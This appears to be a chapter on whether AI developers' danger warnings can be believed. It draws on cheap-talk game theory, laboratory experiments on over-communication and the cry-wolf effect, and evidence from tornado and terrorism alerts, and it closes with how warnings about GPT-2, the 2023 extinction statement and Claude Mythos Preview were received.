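Refinements, focal words and labels help people choose among existing equilibria but cannot create new ones. If both of a developer's gains are positive, no wording of a warning about a single system will change what the receiver does. But the receiver may believe the same developer if it says which of several systems is the most dangerous.

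Suppose a developer has three systems awaiting release, each with an independent 1% chance of being dangerous. The receiver will take precautions only on the system the developer names as the most dangerous. The developer gains 34 if it names a dangerous system and 4 if it names a harmless one, so it names a dangerous system whenever there is one. If all three are harmless, it gains 4 whichever it names. The named system is dangerous with probability 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, so the receiver is right to take precautions.

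The developer would like precautions on all three systems. It can't get them, because the receiver knows it would claim that all three were dangerous whether or not this was true. Having to choose one makes the statement informative, since warning about one system means not warning about another.

| Number of systems compared | Probability that the named system is dangerous | Receiver's average loss per system |
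|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10 |
| 2 | 1.99% | 10 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 6.8 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.4 |

With two systems, the probability is just below the 2% threshold, so the receiver still does nothing. With ten, the comparison removes more than three-quarters of the loss from babbling, even though it sometimes misses a second dangerous system.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed in 2010 that such comparisons can persuade even when the speaker wants the same thing whatever the truth is. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) generalizes two of their theorems. One result concerns a receiver that estimates several quantities at once, such as the severity of several risks. If the sender values any estimate between two others less than the better of those two, there is an equilibrium in which the sender does better than by saying nothing.

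A developer's comparison of two risks is harder to trust when the developer profits more from alarm about one of them. Suppose a company wants as much precaution as possible against both cyberattacks and biological weapons. Each risk is equally likely to have any severity from 0 to 1, and the receiver sets precaution equal to its estimate of the severity. If the company values both kinds of precaution equally, it can honestly say which risk is greater. The receiver then sets precaution at 2/3 for that risk and 1/3 for the other. Total precaution is 1 whichever risk the company names, so the company gains nothing by lying, and the comparison reduces the receiver's expected squared error by a third.

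If the company sells defences against cyberattacks and values alarm about them twice as much as alarm about biological weapons, it will always say that the cyber risk is greater. An informative equilibrium still exists, but the dividing line between the two messages has to shift until the company gains nothing by lying. The message that favours cyber then raises precaution against cyberattacks from 0.50 to 0.61 and lowers precaution against biological weapons from 0.50 to 0.28. The other message changes these levels to 0.39 and 0.72. With cyber precaution counted twice, the company gets a total of 1.5 from either message. The receiver can interpret the messages this way only if it knows how much more the company gains from alarm about cyberattacks, which it may be able to estimate from what the company sells.

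A comparison's value also depends on who chooses the systems. If a developer lists one doubtful system with nine that everyone knows are harmless, naming the doubtful one tells the receiver nothing. If the developer compares its own model with a rival's, the receiver should give the statement no weight, because the developer would benefit from precautions against the rival whichever model was more dangerous. A comparison also only ranks risks, so it can't show whether the greatest one is serious. When the developer names the worst of three systems, all three are harmless about 97% of the time.

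Comparisons might even get information from a developer that prefers to keep quiet. The developer with gains of −4 and −1 would never volunteer the name of a system, because any precaution leaves it worse off. If a regulator required it to name one of its systems for extra testing, it would pick a dangerous one if it had one, because it would lose 1 from precautions there instead of 4.

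## Laboratory experiments on cheap talk and false alarms

In theory, a developer's warnings won't change what anyone does if both of its gains are positive. Experimenters can test predictions like this by paying people to play a cheap-talk game in which babbling is the only equilibrium. Usually the messages still convey some information, and receivers trust them more than is in their own interest.

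### Revealing too much and trusting too much

Cai and Wang (2006) tested Crawford and Sobel's theory on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. An earlier version of their article, *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003), describes the game in detail. In each round, the sender saw a secret number s, which was equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a number a from 1 to 9. They earned these points:

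receiver: 110 − 10 × |s − a|^1.4

sender: 110 − 10 × |s + d − a|^1.4

The receiver wanted to match the secret number, while the sender wanted the receiver to choose a number d higher. Both players knew d, which plays the same role as the bias b in the severity model. Cai and Wang ran three main sessions, each with 28 to 32 students and 20 to 31 rounds. No two students played together more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner. Average earnings ranged from about $10 to $32 across sessions, plus $5 for turning up.

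The table compares the correlations predicted by the most informative equilibrium with those Cai and Wang found. A correlation of 1 means that one number predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help predict the other.

| d | Secret number and message: predicted, found | Message and choice: predicted, found | Secret number and choice: predicted, found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
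| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.54 | 0, 0.21 |

As the theory predicts, less information gets through as interests diverge. But at d = 4, where babbling is the only equilibrium, receivers should always choose 5, and they chose a number between 4 and 6 only about half the time. Economists call this over-communication, meaning that senders reveal more, and receivers rely on messages more, than they would in any equilibrium.

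At d = 4, receivers averaged 65.8 points, less than the 71.6 they could have expected by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Senders averaged 36.9, compared with a predicted 29.5.

The messages were still useful, but receivers discounted them too little. When senders reported a 5, the secret number averaged 3.25, and in 44% of cases it was actually 1. A receiver who knew this would have chosen 3 and expected about 80 points, compared with 70 for choosing 5.

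In *Why Lying Pays*, Kawagoe and Takizawa (2005) used a simpler game. The sender is equally likely to be type A or type B, and says either "I am type A" or "I am type B". The receiver can treat the sender as type A or as type B, or play safe. Each cell lists the sender's payoff first.

| | Treated as A | Treated as B | Receiver plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender is A | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |
| Sender is B | 3, 1 | 2, 4 | 4, 3 |

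A type A sender is a little like a developer who has a dangerous system and wants people to know it. A type B sender is like a developer who has a harmless system but wants people to think it's dangerous, or at least stay unsure. The only equilibria are babbling ones, in which the receiver always plays safe.

Kawagoe and Takizawa ran two sessions at Japanese universities, each with 13 subjects and 13 rounds. Receivers chose the safe action in 78 of the 156 plays, with no trend towards babbling over the rounds. Type B senders claimed to be type A 69% of the time, so only 54% of the senders who claimed to be type A were telling the truth. A receiver does better by believing the claim only if the probability that it is true is above two-thirds, but about a third of the receivers who heard it believed it. A type B sender could therefore expect a payoff of about 3.4 from lying and 2.8 from telling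 the truth.

Communication researchers call this readiness to believe "truth bias". It doesn't seem to come from ignorance of how senders behave, because every subject played both roles. In the session whose individual records survive, four of the 13 subjects usually hid their type as senders but often believed other senders. Only one babbled as a sender and ignored messages as a receiver.

This much honesty would not be enough in the running example. If developers behaved like these students, 82% of those with dangerous systems and 69% of those with harmless ones would warn. A warning would then raise the probability of danger from 1% to about 1.2%, which is below the 2% threshold.

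### Testing whether a new statement is credible

Lai and Lim ran the first experiment devoted to Farrell's test, with 292 students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Under this test, a new statement is credible if the senders it describes, and no others, would gain from being believed.

In their games, the sender is equally likely to be type s or type t. The receiver earns 30 by identifying the type correctly and 20 by playing safe, and a wrong guess earns 8 or nothing. The sender earns 20 if correctly identified. What the sender earns when the receiver plays safe depends on the game:

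- In Game 1, both types earn 30, so both would rather keep their type hidden.
- In Game 2, type s earns 50 and type t earns 10, so only type s would.

In both games, a sender earns 30 from babbling and 20 from honesty, averaged over the two types. Any difference in behaviour between them should therefore come from which types gain by hiding.

In some groups, senders could only claim to be type s or claim to be type t. In others, they could also say that they wouldn't reveal their type. In Game 1 this third message is a credible neologism, because both types gain if the receiver believes it and plays safe, so the honest equilibrium fails Farrell's test. In Game 2 only type s gains, so the message isn't credible and the honest equilibrium passes.

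Each treatment had 40 students and ran for 20 rounds. The last column shows how often senders told the truth and receivers acted on it.

| Game | Third message | Does honesty pass Farrell's test? | Truth told and acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not available | Yes | 66% |
| 1 | Available and credible | No | 21% |
| 2 | Not available | Yes | 55% |
| 2 | Available but not credible | Yes | 39% |

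Honesty was more common where it passed the test, as Farrell's theory predicts. The drop from 66% to 21% and the gap between 39% and 21% are statistically significant, but the drop from 55% to 39% could be due to chance. Senders also behaved roughly as the theory suggests. In Game 1, both types used "I won't tell you" 45% of the time. In Game 2, type s used it 58% of the time and type t 31%. Each treatment had only four independent groups, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

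When honesty broke down in Game 1, receivers still tried to guess the type, as they would not have under babbling, and they often got it wrong. As a result, senders averaged about 19.5 and receivers about 19.3, below the 30 and 20 they would have earned under babbling. Evidently, both sides can end up worse off when people half believe the messages than when everyone ignores them.

The experiment mostly shows that a credible new statement can destroy honest communication. A developer that nobody believes needs a statement that starts honest communication among people who have been babbling. Lai and Lim did not begin with groups stuck in babbling, so their results don't show whether saying "this time it is real" would work.

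### Limited reasoning and dislike of lying

People may over-communicate because they think only a few steps ahead. In Cai and Wang's version of this explanation, the simplest senders tell the truth and the simplest receivers believe them. A slightly more sophisticated sender expects to be believed and reports the number they want the receiver to choose. A slightly more sophisticated receiver expects this and subtracts d. Each further type assumes that the other side is one step behind. Cai and Wang could fit about 75% of their subjects into these types, and a model with this mix of types and some random error produced correlations and payoffs close to those in the experiment.

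They also tested whether receivers were deferring to an expert. When they gave senders only a noisy signal of the secret number, which made them less expert, over-communication did not noticeably change.

Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, provide some support for limited reasoning. They gave Taiwanese subjects a similar game with five possible states, which Wang, Spezio and Camerer had used in 2010, and a simplified version with three. Over-communication appeared again, but behaviour was closer to equilibrium in the simpler version. People can reason further about an easier game, whereas a dislike of lying would not obviously weaken with fewer states.

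Some people do seem to dislike lying, though. In a 2009 experiment by Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz, senders with two possible messages tended to tell the truth, but they became less truthful when they could also stay silent. Silence let them hide the truth without telling an outright lie. The message "I won't tell you my type" does the same, but Lai and Lim argue that dislike of lying can't explain why the two types used it equally in Game 1 and unequally in Game 2.

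They also found signs of a weaker preference, which is to tell the truth when doing so doesn't lower the sender's payoff. About half the time, senders who named a type in Game 1 with three messages expected the receiver to play safe whatever they said. Many told the truth anyway. People like these would keep sending accurate messages to an audience that ignored them. The audience could then gain by listening, at least until senders noticed and had a reason to lie again.

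Lafky, Lai and Lim designed an experiment to separate the effects of preferences and strategic thinking. Most of the truth-telling they classed as strategic was a sensible response to what the sender expected the receiver to do. A sender who expects to be believed may tell the truth for a different reason than one who expects to be ignored, but neither reason requires a strong attachment to honesty.

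AI developers probably over-communicate less than students do. Their lawyers and communications staff can think through how an audience will react, and a company that dislikes lying can choose a phrase that is hard to call false, such as "may have dangerous capabilities". Regulators may also show less truth bias than students, because they can study a warning for longer than a student can study a message.

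### How meanings form and wear out

Students come to the laboratory used to taking words at face value. To remove this influence, Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle (1998) had subjects communicate in symbols with no prior meaning. Senders and receivers with the same interests came to use different symbols for different types, and they settled on meanings faster when they had fewer symbols to choose from. After each period, subjects saw a summary of how other pairs had played, so they could learn from more than their own results.

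Their later games gave the two sides partly conflicting interests. Cai and Wang point out that subjects in these games over-communicated too. The games can't show whether Farrell's test works, because in each one the test either selects the outcome that is best for both sides or rejects every equilibrium.

Lai and Lim returned to this question in their second set of treatments, where 132 students played the same two games in groups of four for 40 rounds. For the first 20 rounds, senders could send only "$" or "%". Lai and Lim then added a third message that they had not described in advance.

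In Game 1, the symbols took on distinct meanings in six of the 12 groups. In three of those six, a third symbol, "&", then came to mean "I could be either type". In Game 2, distinct meanings formed in nine of the 12 groups, but "&" took on this vague meaning in only one of the nine. Senders used "&" 47% of the time in Game 1 and 25% in Game 2. Farrell's test predicts this difference because both types gain from vagueness only in Game 1.

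The new message had a much weaker effect on receivers' performance. Receivers identified the type correctly 49% of the time before "&" became available and 45% afterwards in Game 1, and 53% before and 56% afterwards in Game 2. Neither change is statistically significant. In a control treatment, the new message was the plain phrase "my type is s", and correct identification rose from 51% to 56%, which may also be chance. Subjects understood the phrase, since it kept its ordinary meaning in all seven groups with established symbols, but adding it did not clearly improve communication.

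Messages can also lose their meaning with use. Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two senders compete to influence one receiver, and each sender's preferences were private. The senders revealed more information than equilibrium predicts, but they consistently exaggerated. They exaggerated more over time and communication broke down, much as "extreme" lost its force in the severity model. They find that limited reasoning and learning from experience explain only part of the pattern.

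Cai and Wang, by contrast, found no clear trend in a 31-round session at d = 4. Competition between senders may explain the difference, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways for us to be sure. If competition matters, that is a bad sign for an industry where several companies issue warnings to the same public.

### Repeated false alarms

In the cheap-talk experiments, senders had a motive to mislead. People may also stop listening to an honest source that is often wrong, which psychologists have studied separately as the cry-wolf effect.

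In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. Salting cost money, but an untreated road that froze carried a much larger penalty, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least about 17%. Even advice that applied this threshold perfectly would therefore produce many false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn varied how many false alarms each group received.

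According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the experiment had 354 participants and found a significant cry-wolf effect of moderate size. With the best possible advice, 29 of 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms, or 64%. Participants who received nine more false alarms, 38 out of 56 or 68%, were less likely to follow the advice. (These are shares of warnings, comparable to the honest source's 96%.)

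Very low false-alarm rates also led to worse decisions, and lowering the rate slightly did not significantly change compliance. This weakens Roulston and Smith's case for a stricter warning threshold, because people may be only slightly more likely to heed a forecaster who warns less often.

Stating the probability of freezing helped more. It improved compliance and decisions, and participants trusted the forecasts more. When no freeze follows, a 30% forecast is less obviously wrong than advice to salt the roads.

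In an earlier study with the same task, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) found that participants who first saw inaccurate forecasts continued to distrust them after the forecasts improved. Explaining how the advice worked, or why it would help in the long run, did not raise trust or improve decisions, but adding a probability to the advice did improve decisions.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared advice with probabilities over 100 rounds. In each round, students could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The loss occurred half the time on average. The cost was 25 tokens for some students and 75 for others, so paying was worthwhile on average when the probability of a loss exceeded 25% or 75%, respectively. Each of the eight treatments had 30 subjects, who earned about $17 on average.

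| Information given each round | What it helped people do |
|---|---|
| A recommendation | Keep to their usual action when that was best |
| A probability | Depart from their usual action when that was best |
| Both | Most of the gains from each |

When the cost was 75, the usual action was to take the risk, as in the running example, so a recommendation to pay amounted to a danger warning. These recommendations were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect than probabilities were. The aid recommended paying only when a loss was at least 75% likely, so no more than about one warning in four should have proved false. People can evidently lose patience even with warnings that are right most of the time. Bolton and Katok also found little evidence that explaining how the recommendations worked could substitute for giving the probabilities.

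These results support Roulston and Smith's advice to publish probabilities, but only when the source is honest. The numbers in both experiments came from a computer with nothing to gain. A developer that benefits from alarm can say "a 30% chance of serious harm" as easily as "dangerous", and the receiver has no more reason to believe the number than the word.

### Small stakes and quick answers

Most subjects in these experiments were students, who could lose a few dollars at most. Danger, or its equivalent, was also common. In Lai and Lim's games each type came up half the time, and in Bolton and Katok's experiment the loss also occurred half the time. Nobody had to decide whether to act on a 4% chance of catastrophe, and people may treat rare disasters very differently from frequent small losses.

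The experiments also study a sender's stake and its track record separately, whereas AI developers have both. In the cheap-talk games the sender had a stake, but subjects usually faced changing, anonymous partners, so no sender built up a public record. The weather and cost-loss tasks used a source with a long record and no stake. People might stop heeding a developer's warnings sooner, because they can blame each false alarm on its motives. But the developer might also take more care to avoid false alarms, since it has a reputation to protect.

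With these reservations, communication seems to break down through experience rather than automatically. Subjects in Cai and Wang's and Kawagoe and Takizawa's games could see from the first round what the sender stood to gain, yet many believed the messages. Exaggeration grew with practice in Minozzi and Woon's experiment, and compliance fell after false alarms in the weather task. A series of false alarms may therefore do more to make people ignore a developer's warnings than pointing out its commercial motive.

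Laboratory subjects could learn this way because they usually found out after every round whether the message was true. People who hear that an AI model is dangerous may wait years to find out whether it is, or never find out. They may therefore take longer than the subjects did to stop listening, and they would also take longer to notice if the warnings became reliable again.

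## Field evidence from weather and terrorism warnings

In LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment, people followed advice less often after extra false alarms, but they were playing for small sums. Tornado warnings in the United States pose the same problem to people whose lives are at risk. The National Weather Service, which issues them, counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that 74% of tornado warnings over the previous five years were false.

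Meteorologists call this share of warnings the false-alarm ratio. For the honest source in the running example, it is 96%.

A ratio of 74% may be reasonable, because sheltering is usually brief and a tornado can kill. But *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent a total of 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, and values that time at $2.7 billion a year.

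### False alarms and the response to tornado warnings

If false alarms make people ignore warnings, tornadoes should do more harm in places where warnings have often been false. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested this with American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After controlling for factors such as tornado strength and advance warning time, they found more deaths and injuries where the recent false-alarm ratio was higher. A rise of one standard deviation in the ratio increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%, depending on the area and period used to calculate the ratio.

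Their main weakness is that they have no data on what people did when they heard a warning. Places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that affect casualties, such as how easily people can reach a shelter. Deaths are also rare enough that statistically significant results for them are difficult to get, as *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes* (Cho and Kurdzo, 2019) points out.

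Distrust is one possible link between false alarms and casualties. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports a large regional survey on this. People who thought their local warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning. Opinions about accuracy partly reflected the real local record. But stated intentions are weak evidence of behavior, and people who already trust forecasters may notice fewer of the forecasters' mistakes. An earlier talk with the same title (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2013) described an internet survey of 4,006 people.

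Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 people after 17 storms between 2008 and 2010, within a month of each storm, and asked what they had actually done. They compared the answers with each county's false-alarm ratio over about three years. When the ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. If 70% of people act in one county, this implies that about 66% act in a county whose ratio is 10 points higher. The odds of taking shelter, as opposed to doing nothing, were about 39% lower for the same difference in the ratio.

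Other factors mattered at least as much as false alarms. Not having a family emergency plan was associated with about the same drop in the odds of acting on a warning as a false-alarm ratio nearly 40 percentage points higher.

The people Trainor and colleagues interviewed did not seem to know how often warnings were false. On a scale from 1 to 10, 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2, although in most of their areas more than half of warnings were false. These ratings did not predict who took precautions. People may become less ready to act without consciously counting false alarms, or the counties with high false-alarm ratios may have differed in some other way. The second possibility is hard to rule out with only 17 places to compare. Only 11% of the households in the sample responded, and women and people over 65 were overrepresented.

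Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false alarm ratio had no significant effect on whether people reported taking protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report acting, and the odds were about 8% higher for every 10-point increase in their estimate. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings, and people reported relief and gratitude much more than anger. But 44% said they would be more critical of future warnings, and 55% said they would look for more information before acting.

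The main weakness here is that people reported their own behaviour, in some cases perhaps long after the event. The conflict between the studies is easier to understand if we separate the official record from people's opinions of it.

| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Result where false alarms were more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official record | Deaths and injuries | More of both |
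| Ripberger and colleagues | Opinion | Stated plans | Less protective action, through lower trust |
| Trainor and colleagues | Official record | Recent behaviour | Less protective action |
| Trainor and colleagues | Opinion | Recent behaviour | No clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | Official record | Remembered behaviour | No clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | Opinion | Remembered behaviour | Slightly more protective action |

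The odd result in the last row may arise because people who take shelter at every warning have more reason than others to notice when no tornado comes. People who follow the weather closely may also notice more false alarms and take more precautions. So the result does not show that false alarms encourage people to take shelter.

The disagreement about the official record is harder to explain, and it does not come from a small sample. Lim and colleagues' combined analysis of their first two surveys is compatible with anything from a 3% fall to a 15% rise in the odds of acting for every 10 points on the ratio. For Trainor and colleagues, the range is a fall of roughly 6% to 29%.

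But the county ratio may be a poor measure of what people in the Southeast had experienced, and errors in such a measure tend to hide a real effect. Participants' counties averaged only about 13 warnings in five years, so one extra tornado could change the ratio by 8 points. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. Since October 2007, warnings have covered a storm's expected path instead of whole counties. Cho and Kurdzo report that this change cut the average warned area to about 40% of its former size. Many people therefore never received the warnings in their county's record.

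The two studies also differed in timing. Trainor and colleagues interviewed people just after a serious storm, usually one with a real tornado, while Lim and colleagues asked about whatever past tornado people remembered. On balance, false alarms probably make people somewhat less likely to respond. None of the studies found anything like the complete loss of belief in Aesop's fable, even though about three in four warnings were false.

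Forecasters have nevertheless adopted a higher threshold for warning, which reduced false alarms but led them to miss more storms and give people less warning time, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. But his study with Sutter found that false alarms and warning time affected casualties about equally, so a stricter threshold may not save lives overall. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters to issue a warning when they are undecided.

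### Impact-based warnings and the tornado emergency

Another way to keep warnings meaningful is to reserve a stronger message for the worst cases. On 3 May 1999, as a violent tornado approached the Oklahoma City suburbs, forecasters at the local office thought an ordinary warning would not convey the danger, so they improvised the phrase "tornado emergency". The National Weather Service later adopted it for confirmed, highly destructive tornadoes that threaten populated areas.

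A tornado in Joplin, Missouri, killed about 160 people in May 2011. The National Weather Service's review found that most residents waited for a further sign of danger after the first warning before taking shelter. In 2012 the agency began testing impact-based warnings in Missouri and Kansas, and it later extended them nationwide. These warnings describe the expected damage and state whether someone has seen the tornado or radar has only indicated one. Forecasters can mark the damage threat as "considerable" or, in a tornado emergency, "catastrophic".

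The highest label can stay rare because the worst tornadoes are rare. Cho and Kurdzo count 27,761 tornadoes in the contiguous United States from 1998 to 2017, of which only 190, or 0.7%, were in the top two of six strength categories. A label for these alone would apply about ten times a year. Forecasters also detect strong tornadoes more reliably than weak ones. They issued warnings for 98% of tornadoes in the second-highest category and all 19 in the highest, but for only 67% of those in the lowest. These figures suggest that forecasters have a reasonable chance of choosing the right cases for a rare label, although judging a tornado's strength in advance is harder than detecting it.

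There is less evidence about how people respond. In survey experiments, people have generally said they would be more likely to protect themselves when a warning described worse damage. Some also said they would leave home, which is dangerous if the tornado catches them in a car. Comparing casualties does not show whether the strongest label, "tornado emergency", saves lives. Forecasters use it for the deadliest tornadoes, so more people would probably die under it than under ordinary warnings even if it saved many lives.

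A stronger label could also weaken the one below it, as "extreme" weakened "high" in the severity model. People who know about tornado emergencies may treat an ordinary tornado warning as mild, although even a weak tornado can destroy a mobile home. But forecasters have not extended "tornado emergency" to every storm in more than 25 years of using it. They have little to gain from overusing it, and damage surveys after a storm let other people judge whether they were right.

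### The colour-coded terrorism alerts

The United States government had much less success with a scale for terrorism. In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System. The scale had five levels: green for low risk, blue for guarded, yellow for elevated, orange for high and red for severe.

The national level started at yellow and never fell to green or blue. The government raised it to orange five times between September 2002 and January 2004, for about three months in all. After that it usually raised the level only for particular places or industries. It used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. It also raised all other commercial flights to orange and left them there until the system ended in 2011.

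A passenger in 2010 could learn nothing from the orange level at an airport, because it had been the same for four years. The national level was orange on only about 3% of days, so overuse was not its problem. But officials rarely told the public what the threat was or where it might appear, and mostly asked people to be vigilant while carrying on as normal. When no attack followed, people couldn't tell whether the precautions had worked or there had been no plot. The label's rarity gave it little value because the public could not see how well the government chose when to use it.

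Some people also suspected political motives. The sociologist Robb Willer found in 2004 that President George W. Bush's approval ratings tended to rise after government terrorism warnings. Tom Ridge, who ran the Department of Homeland Security at the time, wrote in his 2009 memoir that colleagues had urged him to raise the threat level just before the 2004 presidential election, and that he had wondered whether politics was the reason. He did not raise it. Both accounts gave the public a reason to doubt later alerts, though neither proves that any alert was dishonest.

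In 2009 the department asked a task force to review the system. It found that the public was at best indifferent to the alerts and at worst had little confidence in them, though they had worked better for institutions such as police forces and local governments. These institutions could get more details from the department and had plans linked to each level.

The National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the colour-coded threat levels in April 2011. Its alerts were either "elevated", for a credible threat, or "imminent", for a credible, specific and impending one. Each alert was to describe the threat as far as security allowed, name the places or industries at risk, and recommend precautions. It would expire on a stated date unless the department extended it. The system had no permanent level, so normally no alert would be in force and a new one would stand out.

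The department issued no alerts for more than four years. In December 2015 it added a third type of message, the bulletin, for general threats that did not meet the standard for an alert. For long periods after that, a bulletin was always in force. The stricter standard kept both types of alert rare, but officials still wanted to warn of vaguer dangers, and the bulletins came to serve much the same purpose as the old yellow level.

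The terrorism scale is a single case with no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effects of vague advice, invisible outcomes and political suspicion. It does suggest that officials cannot make a label meaningful just by using it rarely.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A weather service gains little from alarm. It has some reason to over-warn, since people may blame it more for a missed tornado than for a false warning, but it doesn't raise money from investors by frightening them. Even so, 35% of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed defined a false alarm as a warning given without good cause, and a few said forecasters lied. These people were about as likely to protect themselves as those who thought false alarms were honest mistakes. An audience might be less forgiving of an AI company that profits from alarm, but the tornado studies can't show how much less because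 they all concern the same public agency.

The precautions in the tornado studies are also much less burdensome than those against AI. A household can go to the basement for half an hour without anyone's permission, but a government that delays an AI system or requires a licence may impose large burdens on people who never agreed to them. Willingness to shelter after many false tornado warnings is therefore weak evidence that governments will keep acting after several false AI warnings.

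AI developers' warnings are also too infrequent to give the audience much of a record. In the running example, 4.3% of the honest source's warnings are true, compared with 1% for a source that warns at random. An audience that judges only by how warnings turn out needs about 67 false alarms in a row to raise tenfold the odds that the source is random rather than honest. It needs only eight to tell equally well whether a tornado forecaster's warnings are almost never right or are right 26% of the time. An audience that also counts reassurances can learn faster.

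People can misjudge a source's record even when outcomes are frequent and visible. In Lim and colleagues' first two surveys, people estimated that 39% of local tornado warnings were false, when the actual average was 87%. The National Weather Service does not announce that a warning was false, and people who are relieved to be safe may not dwell on it. An AI company's rivals and critics, however, have good reason to remind people of its past alarms, so its audience could overestimate its false alarms as badly as people in the Southeast underestimate those of their forecasters.

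Volcano warnings are closer to AI warnings because major eruptions are rare and evacuations are expensive. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that people later judged the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean justified, although no major eruption followed, while failures to warn at other volcanoes drew lasting criticism. It suggests presenting alerts as signs of elevated risk instead of predictions, as fire-danger ratings do. But the terrorism colours were also ratings of elevated risk, and they failed with the public. People can see dry grass and know that fires happen most summers, but they had to take the government's word for the terrorist threat. Most people currently have to take a developer's word for the danger of an unreleased model, too.

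Terrorism alerts resemble AI warnings more closely than tornado warnings do, because the evidence is often secret, precautions can hide whether the danger was real, and the sender may benefit from fear. A developer could copy the more useful features of the 2011 terrorism alert system by naming the dangerous capability, the people at risk and the precautions they should take, and by setting a date on which the warning will expire. On that date, the audience could ask what the developer had learned since issuing the warning. These details should help a developer that wants people to respond only to real dangers, but they would do little to restrain one that gains from alarm whether or not the danger is real, because it could invent the details or renew the warning each time it expired.

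## How AI developers' danger warnings have been received

AI developers have issued too few prominent warnings since 2019 to calculate a false-alarm rate. Of the four in the table, only those about GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview are danger warnings in the strict sense, because each concerns one of the developer's own systems. The 2023 statement and the September 2026 calls were about AI in general, but critics also count them when judging whether the companies are credible.

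| Warning | What developers claimed | What outsiders could check | Main reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | People might use the full model for fake news and spam | A small version at first, and the full model from November 2019 | Accusations of hype, then little visible harm |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | AI might cause human extinction | No particular system | Interest from political leaders, few internet searches by the public |
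| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The model's hacking skills make general release unsafe | Tests by the British government and by selected companies | A rush to repair software, and accusations of fear-based marketing |
| Calls to slow down, September 2026 | The dangers are growing too fast | Reports of recent incidents | Public support, and President Trump's reply that the danger is a hoax |

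### GPT-2 and the extinction statement

In February 2019 OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 and withheld the full one for fear of misuse. It called this an experiment and said it might be the wrong decision. Many headlines reduced this to a claim that the model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. Two outside researchers published their own copy of the full model in August, and OpenAI published the original in November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

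Parmy Olson writes in her Straits Times column, *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, that nothing happened after the release except that people grew more curious about OpenAI. This is better evidence than there is for most withheld models, because the public eventually saw what an open release led to. But OpenAI had warned only of a possible danger, and even the honest source in the running example is wrong 22 times out of 23.

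Olson uses the GPT-2 story against Anthropic, which did not exist when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019. This is an example of the shared reputations Tirole described, but the criticism is partly fair because Dario Amodei was then a research director at OpenAI and co-authored the GPT-2 paper.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated the statement's words that September. The public response was weaker. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, and that searches for "AI regulation" were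 close to zero until August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicides. Searches are a crude measure, because someone who believes a warning may not search for it.

Altman signed the statement, and Olson quotes him saying in 2023 that "We face existential risk". Three years later he accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing. His earlier warnings make the accusation awkward, but they don't make it wrong. That same month, after a man threw a petrol bomb at his house, he asked the public to tone down the debate about AI. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* asked who had made the debate so heated.

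### Claude Mythos Preview and the British government's test

Anthropic's warning of April 2026 was much more specific than the extinction statement. The company said that Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software first. Olson conceded that people with no insight into the model would find it hard to tell how far the warnings were scaremongering.

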